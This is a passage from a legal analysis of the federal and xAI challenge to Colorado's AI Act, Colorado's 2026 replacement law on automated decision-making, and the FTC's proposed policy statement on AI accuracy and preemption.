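The Department first argues that the Act compels discrimination. Companies had to guard against the *risk* of unequal results before any court had found them unlawful. The Department says they would therefore track their outcomes by race and sex and adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated federal employment law because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal.

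Colorado's best reply is that federal law creates the same pressure. Congress made employers liable for unjustified disparate impact, so if a duty to avoid it is unconstitutional, much of federal employment law is vulnerable too. Employers can also respond to a disparity lawfully. For example, they can stop giving any applicant credit for an unbroken work history, which is different from raising women's scores or discarding the results of an exam already taken. The Department would have had to show that the Act left companies no such option, but the Act's text left them many.

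The Justice Department also argued that the Act authorizes discrimination through its exemption for diversity, because Colorado would punish unintended disparities while excusing some deliberate ones. The natural reply is that equal protection binds governments, and that a state does not discriminate merely by leaving some private conduct out of one statute. Other civil rights laws would still have applied to a company that used the exemption. The exemption was nonetheless the provision most open to challenge, because the legislature had written a favored purpose into the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. If the Department had won on this point alone, a judge could have struck out the exemption and left the companies' duties in place.

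### What the April 27 order did

No judge has considered any of these arguments. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to pause the case. In the two-page *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), he gave reasons such as saving the parties the cost of litigation. He did not discuss whether the challenge was likely to succeed, which a judge has to consider before granting a preliminary injunction.

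Weiser may not even open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. On its face, the ban protects every company, not only xAI. It also covers any law that replaced or amended the Act in the same legislative session, including the replacement that Polis signed in May. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under whichever law is in force.

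Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on December 15, 2026. xAI then has until January 12, 2027, to file. If the judge rules on March 15, the protected period ends 14 days later, on March 29. The attorney general could never act against an employer for violating the replacement law on February 1, because the order's protection depends on the date of the violation. The attorney general could act against an employer for a violation on April 1, and a win for xAI would probably not help that employer, because xAI's complaint asks the court to block enforcement only against xAI. The judge has no deadline, and each day of delay would extend the protected period by a day. If xAI never filed, the 14 days would never start, and Colorado would have to ask the court to lift the ban.

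Giving up enforcement was a small concession for Colorado, because its leaders were already trying to replace the law. But it meant that even without a repeal, nobody would have enforced the Act on June 30.

A California court denied xAI an injunction against another state AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In September 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota also denied xAI an injunction, this time against a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Minnesota ruling is of little use in predicting the Colorado case, because it was based mainly on xAI's delay in suing and a lack of irreparable harm, and xAI has appealed.

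As of November 16, the Colorado docket listed no injunction request, no answer from the state and no ruling on the merits. Its latest entries, from October 2, concern a lawyer's withdrawal. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked Weiser on October 26 to revise Colorado's proposed rules. The rules were still proposals, so xAI's 28 days had not begun by then. Jena Griswold, who won the November election for attorney general, will take over the case.

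## Colorado's 2026 replacement law and the federal response to it

Governor Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group in October 2025, after legislators had twice failed to rewrite the Act. Its members came from industry, consumer groups, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The group's proposed framework for a new law, released on March 17, 2026, became the basis for Senate Bill 26-189.

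Legislators introduced the bill on May 1, less than two weeks before their session ended. The Senate passed it on May 7, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the House followed within days. Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act in the Senate, also sponsored its replacement. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the original, and several Republican senators added their names to the bill.

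### What went and what stayed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removed most of what federal officials had attacked. It kept the main rights of people who are turned down, though in altered form.

| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replacement law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
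| Risk program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Gone; companies keep records for three years |
| Exemption for diversity efforts | Part of the definition of algorithmic discrimination | Gone, along with the definition |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Gone |
| Developer's documents for customers | Include tests for discrimination | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions |
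| Notice before a decision | To each person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Within 30 days, the system's role in the decision; correction and human review on request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

The 2026 law requires a weaker explanation than the original act did. A company must describe the system's role in a decision but no longer has to give the main reasons for the decision. The human review requirements are harder to compare. A company must offer review only where "commercially reasonable", but the reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, and examine the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

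The replacement also covers some technology that the Act did not. It applies to any "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, so a simple points-based scoring program can qualify even if nobody would call it AI. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. xAI could therefore probably exempt Grok by adding that prohibition to its terms for business customers.

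The replacement may be tougher on developers on only one disputed point, liability for discriminatory outcomes. Section 1707 confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a system materially influenced the decision. The court divides the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed, contracted for or otherwise provided for, and neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The law creates no new right to sue, but it makes the developer more clearly a possible defendant when a rejected applicant brings a discrimination case.

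Under the replacement, the employer whose résumé screener passed 30% of men and 20% of women would not have to measure that gap, and neither would the software company. The employer could post one notice beside its online application form instead of writing to all 2,000 applicants. It would then have 30 days to tell the 1,500 people it rejected what the screener did and how to correct their data or ask for a human review. If a rejected woman sued under state discrimination law and won $100,000, and the court put 40% of the fault on the software company, that company would normally owe $40,000.

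These changes removed both provisions that the Justice Department challenged in its complaint. They also removed the terms that xAI called vague, such as "historical discrimination", and the public summary, which was among the Act's most vulnerable disclosures. xAI can still challenge the law, mainly over the documentation for customers and the liability rule.

### Why Colorado dropped the duty

The xAI lawsuit cannot explain the main change, which was dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The work group proposed that on March 17, and xAI did not sue until April 9. The diversity exemption was an exception to that duty, so it had no purpose once the duty was gone. The impact assessments existed largely to look for discrimination, so they also lost most of their purpose. The suit could have influenced only what legislators decided in the five weeks between its filing and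 Polis's signature.

Trump's executive order is harder to rule out as an influence, because he signed it after Polis had convened the group and before the group released its framework. The failed bill of May 2025 would only have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. Ten months later, after the order, the group abandoned the concept altogether. That sequence is consistent with the order having influenced the group, but also with negotiators giving up on a definition after failing twice to agree on one.

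Some of what legislators kept is also evidence against the order being the main cause. Trump had objected to compelled disclosures as well as to "false results", and the replacement consists mostly of disclosure requirements. A legislature that mainly wanted to satisfy Washington would probably have cut more of them, and would have been unlikely to write a section on developers' liability for discrimination.

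Cost is a simpler explanation, and Polis and Weiser had complained about it well before the order. The replacement drops the most laborious duties. Legislators gave Weiser's department $46,190 to carry it out in the first year, assuming the department would need less than half of an additional full-time position.

The exemptions suggest successful lobbying, though the evidence is circumstantial. Hospitals and school districts had seats in the work group. The final law exempts health care providers in Colorado from most of its duties outside hiring, and lets schools rely on their existing procedures for student records. Insurers and lenders got accommodations too. Similar pressure had worked in other states before Trump signed his executive order. Arnold & Porter notes that in 2025 Utah narrowed its AI law, Texas settled on a version that requires proof of intent to discriminate, and Virginia's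 governor vetoed a bill as too burdensome for industry.

The June 30 deadline explains the replacement bill's timing better than its content. The group negotiated with that date in mind because the original Act would have taken effect if legislators had failed a third time. On April 27, four days before the bill appeared, the court approved Weiser's agreement not to enforce the Act. This relieved some of the pressure, but companies would still have been legally required to comply.

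### The FTC's case against the replacement

The repeal did not satisfy the Trump administration. On July 1, seven weeks after Polis signed the new law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) released a draft of the policy statement that Trump had ordered by March. The public had until July 31 to comment on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its argument, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets it out, has three steps:

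1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best available answer, so users reasonably expect accurate output that serves their own goals.
2. A company that steers output toward some other goal without telling users is likely deceiving them, which Section 5 forbids. Its motive is irrelevant, and obeying a state law is no excuse. Honest errors are not deception.
3. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law impliedly preempts it.

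According to PPC Land, the FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its law, but found that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The agency objects to Section 1707. A developer that might be liable for how customers use its system has a reason to alter the system's output, and the FTC fears it would do so quietly.

### Do users expect accuracy?

The FTC's evidence about users is thin. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC cites a developer's finding that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. That shows that people trust the answers, but it does not show what they think a company has designed its system to do. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF complained in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC offered no survey, study or complaint data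 on that question. They also pointed out that the advertisements the FTC quoted make different promises. For example, xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as safe and secure as well as accurate.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a more surprising critic because it favors uniform federal AI policy over a patchwork of state rules. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others expressly warn users that output may be wrong. The FTC can fairly answer that a warning about mistakes does not disclose deliberate steering.

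The digital rights groups argue that there is no neutral version of an AI system for a company to depart from, because developers decide which answers to reward in training. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease, but find its meaning less clear for one that evaluates job applications.

Reducing bias can also make a system more accurate. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of developers who fine-tune facial recognition to work equally well on black and white faces. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, likewise rejected the idea that removing bias amounts to deception. The FTC's theory is stronger when a developer drops a criterion that has some predictive value, but even then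 the developer deceives its customer only if it doesn't disclose the change.

### Is undisclosed steering deceptive?

Section 5 of the FTC Act would plainly apply if a company advertised a hiring tool as selecting purely on predicted performance and secretly adjusted the scores. But few companies make such a specific promise, so the FTC has to rely on an implied promise and a missing disclaimer.

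Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, doubts that this is enough. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, notes that in *International Harvester* the FTC refused to treat pure silence about a product's hazard as deception, because almost any omission would then qualify. The FTC could reply that AI companies have not been silent, since they constantly advertise what their systems can do. That reply works better against a company that advertises its system as objective than against one that sells employers a résumé screener and says little about it beyond the manual.

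The First Amendment is also an obstacle. The digital rights groups compared the proposal to an agency forcing newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. The FTC would probably answer that it only polices misleading commercial claims. But the administration has joined a lawsuit in which xAI argues that training a model is protected expression. If xAI is right, the FTC also has less room to object to how companies train their models.

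### Does Section 5 preempt Colorado's law?

This is the weakest step. The FTC can rely only on conflict preemption, as Tech Policy Press notes. The FTC accepts that a clear and prominent notice can change what users expect, so a developer could obey both governments by adjusting its system to comply with Colorado law and telling its customers.

As a fallback, the FTC might argue that state law is an obstacle to Section 5's purpose even if companies can obey both. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026) suggests the argument could be that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers to alter output in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But Section 1707 applies existing discrimination laws and does not require anyone to alter output. It would also be odd if Congress had meant Section 5 to preempt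 state liability for conduct that Congress itself prohibits.

Obstacle preemption has also lost favor with some conservative lawyers. According to Moriarty, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. ICLE knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

Even a better argument would have limited effect in a policy statement, which tells the public how the FTC reads the law and expects to enforce it. Such a statement creates no legal duties and cannot override a state statute, and judges must decide for themselves what Section 5 means. The FTC can also issue formal regulations, which are stronger, but Trump did not ask for one. IAPP recounts that in the 1980s the FTC used a regulation to ban some aggressive debt collection tactics that certain states allowed, and a federal appeals court upheld it because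 it displaced state law only where the two directly conflicted.

Colorado's law remains valid, and companies must obey it. The statement could still influence them, because a developer that changes its model to avoid liability in Colorado might have to defend that choice to the FTC. Disclosure would reduce the risk, but the FTC wants something more prominent than a line in the terms of service, and Arnold & Porter considers it unclear whether a company could simply state that its output complies with discrimination law. Disclosure should be manageable for the résumé screener, whose developer must already give employers documentation, but harder for a chatbot with millions of users.

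Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the same theory to attack state laws for the opposite political reasons.

The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and there is no sign that the FTC had adopted a final version by early December.

### The attorney general's rules

The replacement law requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on what companies must tell people after an unfavorable decision and on how correction and human review should work. Attorney General Phil Weiser's office released an interim draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

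Business groups mostly wanted more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would have to comply on January 1 with rules they had barely seen. Weiser's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind anyone later, a fair concern because a new attorney general takes office in January. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, a written policy of leniency and a chance to fix violations. It also asked for a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. That presumption could matter more than the start date because it helps determine which systems the law covers.

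Consumer advocates, by contrast, asked for stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says it made the request with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and that one of its lawyers testified at the hearing.

The April 27 court order already gives companies some of the time they asked for. Weiser does not appear to have published final rules by early December, so xAI's 28-day window to seek an injunction, this time against the replacement law, had probably not begun.
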